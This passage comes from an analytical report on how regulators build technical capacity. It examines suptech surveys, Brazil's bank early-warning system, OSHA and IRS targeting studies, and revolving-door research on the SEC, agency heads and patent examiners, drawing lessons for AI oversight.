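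That may be so, but only 29 of the 112 authorities had a suptech strategy, so no more than 29 can have had all three plans. To describe an authority with all three, the estimates for each single plan, each pair and all three together also have to be combined. Effects in this kind of model don't simply add up, but adding them gives an advantage of 47 tools, more than any authority in the sample had. It seems safer to say that well-organised authorities have more tools, without giving a number.

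### Building in-house and renting from outside

Gambacorta and colleagues also asked about AI tools, and these findings are their most directly relevant to dependence. Of the 76 authorities that answered the questions on AI, 41% were working with it, but nearly all of those were at the research or pilot stage. Only five had deployed an AI tool.

Authorities that relied entirely on outside suppliers were 62 percentage points less likely to be doing anything with AI than those that built their own software, and 76 points less likely to be at the experimental stage. Gambacorta and colleagues think the opacity of vendors' products discourages supervisors. However, they found no reliable difference between the two groups in whether they had working AI tools.

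Authorities that used the public cloud (computing power rented from a commercial provider) were 29 percentage points more likely to have deployed an AI tool than those with no cloud service, and 47 points more likely to be using AI at any stage, including early research.

The samples are very small. The comparison of building with buying uses 36 authorities, and the cloud comparison uses 45, of which five were on the public cloud. Both cloud results only just pass the loosest threshold for statistical significance that economists normally accept, and one or two different answers could have changed them. The findings have also been overstated when repeated. Fernández and colleagues report a 47% increase in the probability of having "functional AI tools", but that number includes authorities that had only begun to look into AI.

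If the pattern holds up, it weakens the case that in-house capacity makes regulators independent. A regulator's own developers may be good at learning what AI can do but still need a large technology company's computers to put anything into service. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 46% of regulators use no cloud at all. Among those that do, Microsoft's Azure is the most common, and most regulators' AI workflows run on foundation models from outside suppliers. For a bank supervisor, this is mainly a question of security and price, but an AI regulator could end up renting from a company it regulates.

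Few authorities only build or only buy their suptech. In the 2024 State of SupTech survey, 68% had used their own IT departments to develop it, and about half had bought software or hired a vendor, so many must have done both.

### Who supplies the people

Skilled staff are harder to get than computing power, which can be rented by the hour. In the 2024 survey, 63% of authorities named limited data analytics skills as a barrier to suptech, 60% named limited technical IT skills, and 51% named money.

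The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, has asked its members how they deal with this. Its early 2025 survey covered 49 authorities that together oversee more than three quarters of the world's securities markets by value, according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026). The press release, which Disruption Banking reprinted as *IOSCO publishes Report on Supervisory Technology (SupTech)* (2026), says that authorities currently prioritize hiring from outside over developing their existing staff. Training relies heavily on online and ad hoc courses.

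Experts hired from outside are more likely to have ties to the industry than inspectors trained by the regulator. The press release does not say where the new staff come from, so this is a reason to look at their careers, but it is not yet evidence of capture.

Some authorities borrow experts instead. Wellington and Resch describe a scheme, run by the World Economic Forum and the Cambridge SupTech Lab, in which private companies lend staff to financial supervisors for short remote projects. In one project, Abhi, a Pakistani financial technology company, designed a system for a central bank in the Middle East that turns public complaints in Arabic and English, including handwritten ones, into structured records. The system uses only open-source components and can run on the central bank's own machines, so the bank should be able to keep using it without Abhi.

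The other project they describe was in Mongolia, where the financial regulator was doing much of its work by hand and in Excel. Regnology, a company that sells technology for regulatory reporting, studied the regulator's procedures and wrote it a plan for adopting suptech. The plan gave priority to automated data reporting, which is what Regnology sells. That may well be what Mongolia needed most, and a regulator with so few resources may have had no better source of advice. But a reporting company will naturally notice reporting problems, so its advice can go wrong even if nobody is dishonest.

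*The Global State of SupTech* (Amstad, 2026) offers some evidence against the worry that vendors are driving adoption. Marlene Amstad chairs both the Swiss financial regulator and the IOSCO forum behind the survey. In a speech on the results, she said that only a minority of authorities cited the mere availability of tools as a reason for adopting them, while 91% gave efficiency and effectiveness high or critical priority. Just over half had a dedicated suptech budget, and most uses were only partly implemented. However, few regulators would be likely to say in a survey that they bought software because a vendor was selling it.

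### People with a stake in the answers

The State of SupTech surveys come from organisations that want suptech to spread. The Cambridge SupTech Lab keeps a database of vendors, develops prototypes with established vendors, and sells or supplies training and technical help. Its partner, Digital Transformation Solutions, owns a platform that catalogues suptech tools. These interests don't make the figures false, and the Lab also publishes unflattering ones, such as the low share of authorities that regularly use generative AI. But findings of high adoption and of an alarming shortage are both good for business, because they suggest to authorities that others are already buying suptech and that they need to start.

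Four of these publications also rely on the same questionnaire, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Gambacorta and colleagues used the Lab's data, and one of them works at the Lab, as does Elia Resch. Staff of Digital Transformation Solutions helped to write the S&P Global article. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and IOSCO each ran their own survey, and both also describe widespread but shallow use, which gives the finding some independent support.

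The sources disagree about where progress is fastest. Amstad said that smaller authorities and those in emerging markets often move first, but the Cambridge survey found them far behind. Perhaps the emerging-market authorities that answered IOSCO were unusually keen. Smaller and emerging-market authorities may also be moving fast from a low base.

More seriously, hardly any of these numbers measure effectiveness. In the 2024 State of SupTech survey, 82% of respondents said suptech was effective in helping them detect and reduce risks, but the respondents were often senior staff at authorities that had paid for the tools. In the later Cambridge survey, 63% of regulators said they found it difficult to measure the value of AI. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the surveys had different respondents and suptech is a wider category than AI. Still, it is hard to see how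 so many authorities could be confident of results that most regulators in the later survey found difficult to measure.

Regulators with less experience of these tools also seem to be more enthusiastic about them. Authorities in developing countries had fewer tools than those in advanced economies but reported better results from them. In the Cambridge survey, 36% of regulators in emerging and developing economies expected AI to be transformative for their objectives by 2030, compared with 17% in advanced economies, where regulators were already using it more. One possible explanation is that a first tool helps more than a tenth, especially where it replaces paper records. But if the ratings simply recorded success, one would not expect optimism to be lower where use is higher.

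A few authorities have reported specific time savings. According to Fernández and colleagues, Italy's securities regulator cut the time it takes to analyse a green bond disclosure for misleading claims from four hours to ten minutes. A central bank they interviewed cut certain risk reviews from a week to less than a day, and its AI agent also flagged issues that people doing the review by hand might have missed. These savings add real capacity, but studies of the banks are needed to tell whether they change what banks do, since a supervisor can use the spare time to follow up more cases or to read more documents.

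### What interviews add

Surveys with fixed answers can't reveal much about influence, because few regulators would describe themselves as captured. Outsiders speak freely in interviews, but they may have seen only part of what they describe.

Fifteen of the 17 people Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies influencing the agenda by shaping which problems policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen described advocacy such as lobbying, and ten described academic capture, in which industry money steers what researchers study. Nine brought up companies' control over information. Deference to the industry's status and influence over the media each came up in seven interviews.

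A regulator's own engineers would help most with the control of information, which only about half of the experts mentioned. They might also help with status, for the reasons Kwak gives, but would do little about lobbyists. Staff who can measure a harm can force it onto the agenda, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but they may also steer their agency toward the harms they know how to measure.

The counts record how many people raised a subject and are not a ranking of importance. People raise what they can see, so they are more likely to mention lobbying, which leaves a trail of meetings and documents, than a test result that a company never disclosed. With 17 interviews, the difference between nine and ten is not meaningful.

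Wei and colleagues nonetheless recommended building technical expertise in civil society and in government, where it would make officials less dependent on companies and industry-funded experts. They also recommended independent funding for AI research, stronger rules on transparency and ethics, and better access to policymaking for civil society, so they evidently did not expect technical expertise alone to solve the problem. Building expertise outside government seems especially sensible, because outside experts can notice when the regulator's own experts have stopped raising concerns.

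Aitken and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute made a similar recommendation in a 2022 study, for which they spoke to British regulators from many fields. That range makes the study a useful check on the other evidence, almost all of which comes from finance. The regulators described gaps in skills and resources, and too little coordination with one another. The researchers proposed a shared hub of AI expertise that all the regulators could use.

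The case for sharing technical staff is mostly practical, since a small regulator can't outbid a technology company for even one good machine-learning engineer and might not have enough work for that person. Four of Britain's larger regulators, responsible for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct, already work together on digital questions through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. A hub would extend that kind of help to regulators with less money. But many agencies would then rely on the judgement of the same few people, so a company that won those people over would gain far more than from influencing a single regulator.

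Neither study tested whether expertise reduces capture. Both started from regulators' or experts' accounts of what was missing, and people who feel a lack of expertise will naturally recommend more of it. Their agreement is still some evidence, because one group was thinking about industry influence and the other mainly about doing the job properly.

### Does using AI help a regulator to oversee it?

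Many writers reasonably assume that using AI makes a regulator better at regulating it, but the experience might not carry over. Someone who has watched a model invent a citation in an internal report will probably ask a bank better questions about its chatbot. Experience also seems to accumulate. World Bank staff, in their contribution to the Cambridge report, observed that authorities with the more advanced uses of generative AI had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. However, a team that builds a document summariser learns little about discrimination in lending, and the work takes time it could have spent examining lenders' credit models.

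The surveys cover regulators' own use of AI but do not test whether it makes them better at supervising firms' AI. Fernández and colleagues place regulators' uses of AI on a single ladder, with internal office work at the bottom and the supervision of firms' AI at the top. The ladder sorts activities and does not show how authorities develop, although it can make office use look like preparation for supervision. The Cambridge researchers found that 28% of regulators were at least piloting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own), compared with 52% of firms, and warned of a regulatory blind spot. But a regulator with no agents of its own could still supervise firms' agents well.

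The same Cambridge survey also asked regulators how their own use of AI affected objectives such as consumer protection and fighting financial crime. Between 40% and 60% called it supportive, depending on the objective, and few called it a challenge. The objectives did not include overseeing firms' AI.

The Cambridge researchers could easily run a first test of whether regulators that use AI more are also more likely to collect data on its use by firms. They asked the same regulators about both, but the chapter on regulators reports the answers separately. Twenty-five regulators put themselves on the top two steps of the AI adoption scale. If their own use of AI made no difference, about six of them should be collecting data on firms' use, in line with the overall rate of 24%. If the number were 15, that would start to suggest a link. Even then, the comparison would need to be among authorities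 with similar budgets, and with only 25 advanced users there would be few to compare.

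## Studies of what happens when regulators adopt data tools

Nearly two hundred financial authorities report using suptech, but researchers need records from both the regulator and the firms to learn whether it changes what firms do. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) had both for Brazil in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, which they describe as the first empirical analysis of how suptech influences banks' behaviour. Van Doornik works at the central bank whose system they studied, which probably helped them get confidential data but is also a reason for other researchers to repeat the study.

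### How Brazil's early-warning system works

Since the end of 2010, Brazil's central bank has used software to check the reports of the banks and other lenders it supervises. The software compares each institution with its own past, so a sharp fall in capital can set off an alert even if the institution still has more than the legal minimum. It also compares the institution with similar ones, which can reveal that its profits are falling while theirs are not. It also looks for inconsistent figures, such as branch deposits that don't add up to the total the parent bank reported. The central bank keeps the actual rules secret, so these examples are hypothetical.

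After an alert, analysts in a monitoring unit write up the concern and pass it to supervisors, who gather more information and decide how to respond. They may exchange a few emails with the institution or visit it. Degryse and colleagues call the supervisors' response a "SupTech event". The central bank doesn't announce these events, and they involve no fine or demand for more capital. Half of the institutions resolved the concern within about 25 days.

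The study covers 1,285 institutions that lend to companies, of which 204 had at least one event between 2010 and 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each affected institution's accounts over the 24 months after its first event with the change at institutions that had not had one.

### What the banks did next

After an event, affected banks reported about 20% more bad loans than they otherwise would have, and set aside about 20% more money for expected losses. Bad loans averaged about 4% of assets in the sample, so the increase was roughly 0.8 percentage points. The banks' capital and total lending did not change measurably.

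Reported bad loans probably rose because the banks had been understating them, rather than because supervision failed. The best evidence comes from companies that borrowed from several banks. After an event, the affected bank's credit ratings for its riskiest borrowers moved closer to the ratings that other banks gave the same companies, which suggests that its earlier ratings had been too generous.

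Affected banks also became more careful about lending to companies that were behind on their payments. Degryse and colleagues compared the same company's loans from different banks in the same quarter, so a change in how much the company wanted to borrow can't explain the result. They report in their summary that credit to these weak borrowers fell by 5%, but their detailed estimates range from 3% to 5%, and the estimate with the most controls is at the bottom of that range. Interest rates for weak borrowers rose by about a tenth (for example, from 30% to about 33%), and their loans became about 15% shorter.

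Weak companies that relied more heavily on affected banks couldn't fully replace the lost credit elsewhere, and their employment and revenue fell by about 1%. Whether that harm was justified depends on how many of these companies would have failed anyway, which the study doesn't estimate.

These effects are modest compared with those of a full inspection. Degryse and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which banks cut credit to unproductive companies by 20% and 60% after inspectors reviewed their loans on site. The Brazilian effects also faded and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after 15 to 18 months, so a regulator that wanted a lasting change would presumably have to intervene repeatedly.

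Most surprisingly, when one bank had an event, other banks in the same municipality that supervisors had not contacted reported 12% more bad loans and set aside 10% more for losses. Degryse and colleagues think that these banks heard about the event and concluded that the supervisor could see more than they had assumed. If so, counting only the banks that a regulator contacts would miss a large part of a tool's effect. But a local slump could produce the same pattern, because it would create bad loans at several banks at once and make an alert at one of them more likely. The comparison adjusts only for changes that affect the whole country.

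### Would the banks have changed anyway?

The central bank didn't choose banks at random. Affected banks were larger, less profitable and less well capitalised than the others, so they might have ended up with more bad loans whatever the supervisor did.

Degryse and colleagues tested this in several ways. In the nine months before an event, the affected banks' bad loans and provisions moved in line with those of the other banks. The results held when the researchers compared each affected bank only with an unaffected bank that had looked similar in the previous year, and when they compared banks that had an event with banks whose event came more than two years later. The results also held when they left out the few events that concerned lending, where a supervisor might have told the bank which loans to reclassify. The effect disappeared when they gave banks made-up event dates.

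These checks deal well with banks that were always different or were already getting worse, but less well with a problem peculiar to early-warning systems. Suppose two banks both report that 4% of their assets are bad loans, and the software flags one because its profits have slipped. A year later that bank reports 4.8% and the other still reports 4%. The supervisor's email may have made the flagged bank report more honestly, or its borrowers may have been in trouble all along and the bad loans would have surfaced anyway. The banks' identical records before the alert can't settle which explanation is right, because the system is designed to detect trouble before it appears in such records. More accurate software will therefore seem to have a larger effect on what banks report, even if the emails change nothing.

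In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, a set of comments on an earlier draft, Peia suggested comparing affected banks with banks that had an alert but heard nothing from supervisors. That would be a much better test, although supervisors presumably act on the more worrying alerts, so even these groups would differ. The published study doesn't include this comparison. For now, the strongest reply to the objection is the evidence from shared borrowers. A company's troubles affect every bank it owes money to, so they can't explain why one bank's rating of it moved towards the others'. It also helps that the rise in bad loans began almost immediately.

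Peia also pointed out that the comparison group included unaffected banks in the same town. If those banks were also reporting more bad loans, the study would understate the main effect. Degryse and colleagues later removed them and got similar results. Peia's other concern was that few institutions had a second event, which could mean that the first one had a lasting effect or that banks had learned what sets off an alert. The first explanation fits poorly with effects that fade within 18 months. If banks are learning to avoid alerts, the software will become less useful, and the banks will look safer in its statistics.

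### Did the tool or the supervisors make the difference?

The study measures what happens when supervisors contact a bank after an alert. It can't compare supervision with and without the tool, because the software monitored all 1,285 institutions. If the same supervisors had chosen banks by their own judgement, they might have found equally good cases or much worse ones.

Degryse and colleagues split the events by how experienced the teams handling them were. Reported bad loans rose by about 0.8% of assets after events handled by more experienced teams, but didn't rise after those handled by less experienced teams. Money set aside for risky loans rose by 0.7% of assets with more experienced teams and 0.3% with the others, though the smaller figure was not statistically significant. If this is right, an agency that buys software but saves on senior staff could lose most of the benefit.

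The difference between experienced and inexperienced teams is uncertain. The estimate of zero for inexperienced teams has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the true effect could be nearly as large as that for experienced teams. The paper reports no direct test of the difference, and a rough calculation from its figures suggests that it would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The paper also does not define experience, which could mean years in the job or familiarity with a certain kind of bank. Finally, managers may give experienced teams the most serious cases, where there is more to uncover.

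Even a solid difference between experienced and inexperienced teams wouldn't prove that tools and staff strengthen each other. Suppose that experienced teams raise reported bad loans by 20% after an alert and inexperienced teams by 5%, but that without alerts the increases would have been 15% and zero. Experience matters a great deal here, but the alert adds five percentage points for both kinds of team, so it is no more useful to the experienced ones. To find out whether experience makes the tool more useful, a central bank would need to give alerts to some teams of each kind and withhold them from others.

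Still, the two plausibly work together. Degryse and colleagues attribute the results to moral suasion, meaning that a bank becomes more careful once it understands what the supervisor thinks and could find out. An experienced supervisor can explain a concern better and is probably also less likely to accept a complicated excuse of the kind Hakenes and Schnabel describe. Banks in cities without a central bank office reacted clearly, perhaps because they had thought they were not being watched, while the estimate for banks near an office is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

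About 60% of the events concerned failures to comply with regulations, and these account for nearly all of the effect. Events about inconsistent reporting had little effect. This is hard to square with the idea of software that catches risks before anyone breaks a rule. Banks may find it easier to ignore a supervisor's concern when no rule backs it.

### A supervisor that lost its staff

The accidental loss of staff at a US regulator's regional office shows what can happen when reports keep coming in but hardly anyone is left to act on them. In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations (savings banks that mostly made home loans) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice and offered its employees little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit, which left only two field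 supervisors for almost 500 savings banks.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares federally chartered savings banks in those five states with savings banks elsewhere that were subject to the same rules. The comparison is unusually reliable because the reasons for the move were political and practical, and unrelated to how the savings banks were doing. The extra rise in risky property investments at the affected savings banks averaged 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets over roughly the two years after the move, and exceeded 7 points at the end of 1985. These savings banks also grew 15% to 21% faster. The increase in risk stopped in early 1986, when other regions sent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive work.

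Kandrac and Schlusche checked whether regional conditions could explain the extra risk, since oil prices were falling after a rapid rise in the 1970s and energy money had financed a property boom in Texas. Savings banks in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Texan savings banks didn't react more strongly than others in the region. Commercial banks of similar size in the same five states, also under a different supervisor, showed no change.

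The savings banks filed financial reports throughout, and a simple tool that analyzed those reports might have been falsely reassuring. The banks' headline capital ratios improved by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points compared with savings banks elsewhere. But the improvement came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without them the ratio fell by about one percentage point. These items were in the reports, so software written by someone who knew these tricks could have caught them, though someone would still have had to call the bank.

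Kandrac and Schlusche also estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the public insurance fund. To get these figures, they measured how strongly risky assets predicted failure among savings banks outside the region, applied that relationship to the extra risk inside it, and multiplied the resulting number of failures by the region's average cost per failure. The rise in risky investments is much better established than this cost estimate.

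This study is about staff in general. The supervisors who quit had visited savings banks and judged their loans and managers. The separate corps of examiners, who checked the books for technical compliance, shrank much less. This is some reason to think the savings banks had feared the supervisors' judgement and authority, but examinations also fell by 28%, so the study can't fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations.

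### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, so choosing them better could matter a lot. Each year from 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces that had reported high injury rates two years earlier. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software chose some at random.

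Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the lottery as a natural experiment in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Their sample contains about 16,000 cases of a workplace appearing on a list between 2001 and 2010 (described in an online appendix). They found that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

That figure is larger than the result of the analysis the researchers had planned. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, the planned analysis found a 4% reduction in injuries, or 0.8 per inspection, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the gap arises because, within the next three years, OSHA inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes the two groups more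 alike. A simple correction for this would raise the estimate to about 5%. The rest of the gap probably comes from other choices, such as a longer follow-up. Inspections very likely prevent injuries, but the true reduction may be smaller than 9%.

The researchers then asked what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections but a different list of workplaces. One machine-learning model predicted which workplaces would have the most injuries. Another estimated where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, but these weren't always the same workplaces, as some dangerous ones don't improve after an inspection. Because the lottery had assigned inspections at random, the researchers could take the workplaces that a new rule would have chosen and compare those OSHA had inspected with those it had not.

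| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's actual rule |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (actual) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

Only the first row describes a policy that OSHA used. The others are simulations, but their gains don't depend on data OSHA wouldn't have had yet, because a version of the models trained only on earlier years worked about as well on later ones. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) estimates that such methods could lead to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade and argues that OSHA should adopt them.

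Most of this gain doesn't require machine learning. Using four years of injuries instead of one takes OSHA from 1.0 to 1.9, three-quarters of the way to the best result, and requires only a spreadsheet. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) explains that one bad year is often bad luck, but four usually indicate a real problem. It suggests using complex models to find how much a rule could improve, then looking for a simple rule that captures most of the improvement. A regulator can also explain a simple rule to the firms it inspects and defend it in court. OSHA lacked someone to test its rule against an alternative, and that kind of technical capacity is much cheaper than a machine-learning system.

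OSHA has moved a little in this direction. Its revised programme still selects workplaces by the injury rates they report, but one criterion now covers workplaces whose rates rose over three years, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program*. Because the programme relies on reported rates, a firm can lower its risk of inspection by reporting fewer injuries. The simulations also assume that firms would have behaved the same under a new rule, but firms that could predict an inspection might fix problems early or manipulate their records.

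### An algorithm with the wrong goal

A data tool can accurately find what an agency designed it to find and still do harm because the agency chose the wrong target. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects many tax returns for audit automatically, without knowing the taxpayer's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for 2014, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

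The range is wide because the researchers couldn't see race either. They used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, and used two methods that should bracket the true difference. For some taxpayers in North Carolina, they could check the assumptions behind this approach against records in which people had stated their race.

Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. At every level of unpaid tax, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used research audits that the IRS conducts on randomly chosen returns. These audits show what the IRS would find on returns that its usual system would never have picked, so the researchers could test different selection rules on them.

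| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulated: largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulated: largest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The two simulated rules use the same kind of model and much the same data, but one targets wrongly claimed credits and the other targets all unpaid tax. The first comes close to reproducing the actual disparity, and public documents describe finding wrongly claimed credits as the aim of the main IRS programme for these audits. The second reverses the disparity, because people who hide business income owe the largest sums and are disproportionately not Black. It would also find more unpaid tax.

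The IRS had a practical reason for its choice. It can check a claimed child by post, whereas auditing a business takes more skilled staff and costs more per case. An agency short of expertise may therefore aim its algorithm at the violations that are cheapest to prove, which tend to be committed by people with simple affairs and no accountant. Better-advised people can then benefit even if nobody has captured the agency. The third row is a simulation, however, and the IRS would need the staff to carry out those audits before it could collect the money.

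### What carries over to the oversight of AI

Brazil's supervisors had hundreds of similar institutions filing regular accounts. There are only a few leading AI developers, so comparing each one with its peers would reveal little. Checking whether a company's own statements are consistent should work better for AI. A regulator could compare the safety results a company publishes with the company's incident reports, or with results from repeating the tests itself. Developers change their products within months, so a change in behaviour that lasts 15 months might cover more than one generation of models.

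Moral suasion may transfer less well to AI regulation. A Brazilian bank that ignored an email knew that the central bank could inspect it and impose sanctions. A body that tests AI models by invitation has no such powers, although it could embarrass a company by publishing its results. Events backed by a rule accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that better software would not make up for missing legal powers.

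None of these tools examined an AI system, so the studies can't show whether using AI makes a regulator better at judging AI systems. They also don't compare tools that regulators built with tools they bought. An authority could test the difference by randomly assigning a commercial product to some regional offices and an in-house product to others, then tracking the firms each office supervises. Until someone does this, the case for building in-house has to be based on independence and control rather than better results.

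AI regulators could, at little cost, choose some of their cases at random, as OSHA and the IRS did. Without those random cases, nobody could have discovered that the two agencies' selection rules were poor. An AI regulator that tests only the models it suspects will not find the problems in the others. If it picked the models or uses of AI for a tenth of its tests by lottery, both the regulator and outside researchers could check its judgement. Academics with access to government data did most of the analysis in the OSHA and IRS studies, so a regulator may not need to employ all of this expertise itself.

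The studies measure effectiveness much better than they measure capture. The estimates suggest that the cases of Brazil's more experienced supervisors produced stronger results, which is mild evidence against the idea that long contact with banks makes supervisors sympathetic to them. But people who can find a bank's hidden losses are also useful to banks, and Degryse and colleagues don't report where any of these supervisors went to work next.

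## Studies of regulators who move to and from industry

Other researchers have compared how regulators did their jobs with where they went to work next. Most of this work tests two rival predictions. Under the human-capital hypothesis, firms hire former regulators for their expertise, so staff who want an industry job enforce strictly to build and demonstrate it. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, firms hire people who have done them favours or who still have friends at the agency, so staff who want an industry job are lenient with possible employers.

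The hypotheses also predict different effects after the move. A firm that gained knowledge by hiring a regulator should follow the rules better, while one that gained influence should get gentler treatment for the same conduct. In either case, an outside observer would see a firm that has less trouble with its regulator.

The same examiner could fit both hypotheses if she were strict with most firms to earn a reputation but lenient with the few she would like to work for. A study comparing examiners who left for industry with those who stayed would then find that the leavers were stricter, while a study comparing how she treated different firms would find that she was lenient with her future employer. This difference in what researchers compared may explain much of their apparent disagreement.

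### Lawyers who prosecute in open court

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) provides some of the best evidence for the human-capital hypothesis. It follows the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms, and the rest had gone elsewhere.

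The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Charging a chief executive usually provokes a harder fight and makes an influential enemy. They didn't count wins because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, and a settlement can mean that either side gave in.

Lawyers who left for law firms got much the same results as the others, except that damages were higher in the cases where the SEC collected any. The pattern was clearer when the researchers ranked the law firms by how often they defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of that ranking, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had cases with 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against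 the chief executive. Firms that do more SEC defense work seem to prefer lawyers who were more aggressive enforcers at the SEC.

A simpler explanation is that able lawyers get both tougher results and better job offers, without anyone changing their behaviour to impress an employer. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for elite law schools, experience and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving, and the results held, but these are rough measures of ability. They argue that the distinction matters little for policy, since the SEC got tougher outcomes either way, but it does affect what a ban on moving to industry would do. A ban would make existing staff less tough if the hope of a job makes them work harder, but would do harm only by putting off good applicants if ability explains everything.

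There were three exceptions, each in only one of the three measures of toughness. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those in the Washington office, close to the SEC's decision-makers, were less likely to have brought cases with criminal proceedings. Damages were lower when the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge the chief executive. The researchers made five such comparisons on each measure, and one or two of the fifteen results would probably have looked significant by chance. The finding about damages is perhaps the most worrying, because friendship between former colleagues could plausibly explain it.

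The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who persuaded the agency not to bring a case. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC could hardly avoid filing charges and a lenient lawyer would have had to go easy on the defendant afterward. They found no sign of such leniency, but this shows little about less publicized cases, which the SEC could have dropped unnoticed.

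### Agency heads and complicated rules

Agency heads who move to and from industry can also look tough. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) summarises a study of the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. A head counts as a revolving-door regulator only if they worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running the agency. A draft with the detailed figures, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), reports that agencies with such heads issued 53% more enforcement actions a year than other agencies. They also made more rules, mostly ones that added obligations instead of removing them.

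The draft's estimate that penalties were 486% higher under revolving-door regulators is hard to take literally. Duchin and Wang translate it into $831 million more per agency each year, but the average agency collected only $171 million, and revolving-door regulators held about half of the posts. Even if the other heads had collected nothing, the average gap would have been about $357 million. The estimate for the number of enforcement actions is more reliable, but it is still only a correlation, since the two groups also differed in party, education and time in office, and an agency head can inherit big cases that a predecessor started.

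Revolving-door heads were also 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity. Duchin and Wang measured a rule's complexity by counting its words, its terms that impose a duty (such as "must"), and its logical terms (such as "if" and "or").

Complex rules can help a regulator's later career because they make inside knowledge scarce. A company's own lawyers can read and follow a rule that requires AI developers to report every serious incident within three days. But if the deadline depends on the size of the model, who was using it and which of twelve exemptions applies, the company may pay well for someone who helped write the exemptions and knows whom to call about them. Economists call such knowledge and contacts "bureaucratic capital". In the sample of agency heads, 58% later worked as consultants.

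Zheng (2015), in *The Revolving Door*, describes a broader version of the same incentive, in which regulators can use more enforcement actions, higher penalties and wider legal powers to expand the market for services they will later sell. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found some evidence of this demand. Companies appointed 10% to 29% more former officials after an agency's rules became considerably more restrictive for them.

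This complicates the usual reading of the evidence, that a tough regulator is an independent one. A regulator who makes rules needlessly intricate isn't captured in the ordinary sense, since many of the regulated firms would prefer simpler rules. But the public doesn't gain much from the extra complexity either, and intricate rules give firms more room for the complicated arguments that Hakenes and Schnabel worry about. Someone who knows an industry well, though, may write long rules to close loopholes she knows about, and a word count can't distinguish those rules from needlessly long ones.

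### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

Trial lawyers and agency heads do quite different work from people who evaluate AI models. Patent examiners are a closer match, since they make technical judgements about a named applicant's work, have a lot of discretion, and can earn more as patent attorneys. A US patent examiner with two years' experience makes roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can make $160,000.

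Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about a million patent applications and found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 67 of every 100 applications would approve 76 to 79 of every 100 from a future employer. These employers were law firms that file applications for inventors, rather than the technology companies that own the inventions.

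Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm, so differences in examiners' generosity or in the strength of firms' applications can't explain the result. The patent office also assigns applications more or less at random within its specialist units, so examiners can't pick the easy ones.

An examiner might still genuinely admire one firm's work, approve more of it for that reason and then apply for a job there. Three further findings make this unlikely to be the whole story:

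- Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal area as the one that did. Grant rates for these neighbours were 6% to 11% higher.
- Leniency towards the future employer averaged 16 percentage points in years when private companies were adding many jobs, and about 7 points in years when they weren't.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they tended to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

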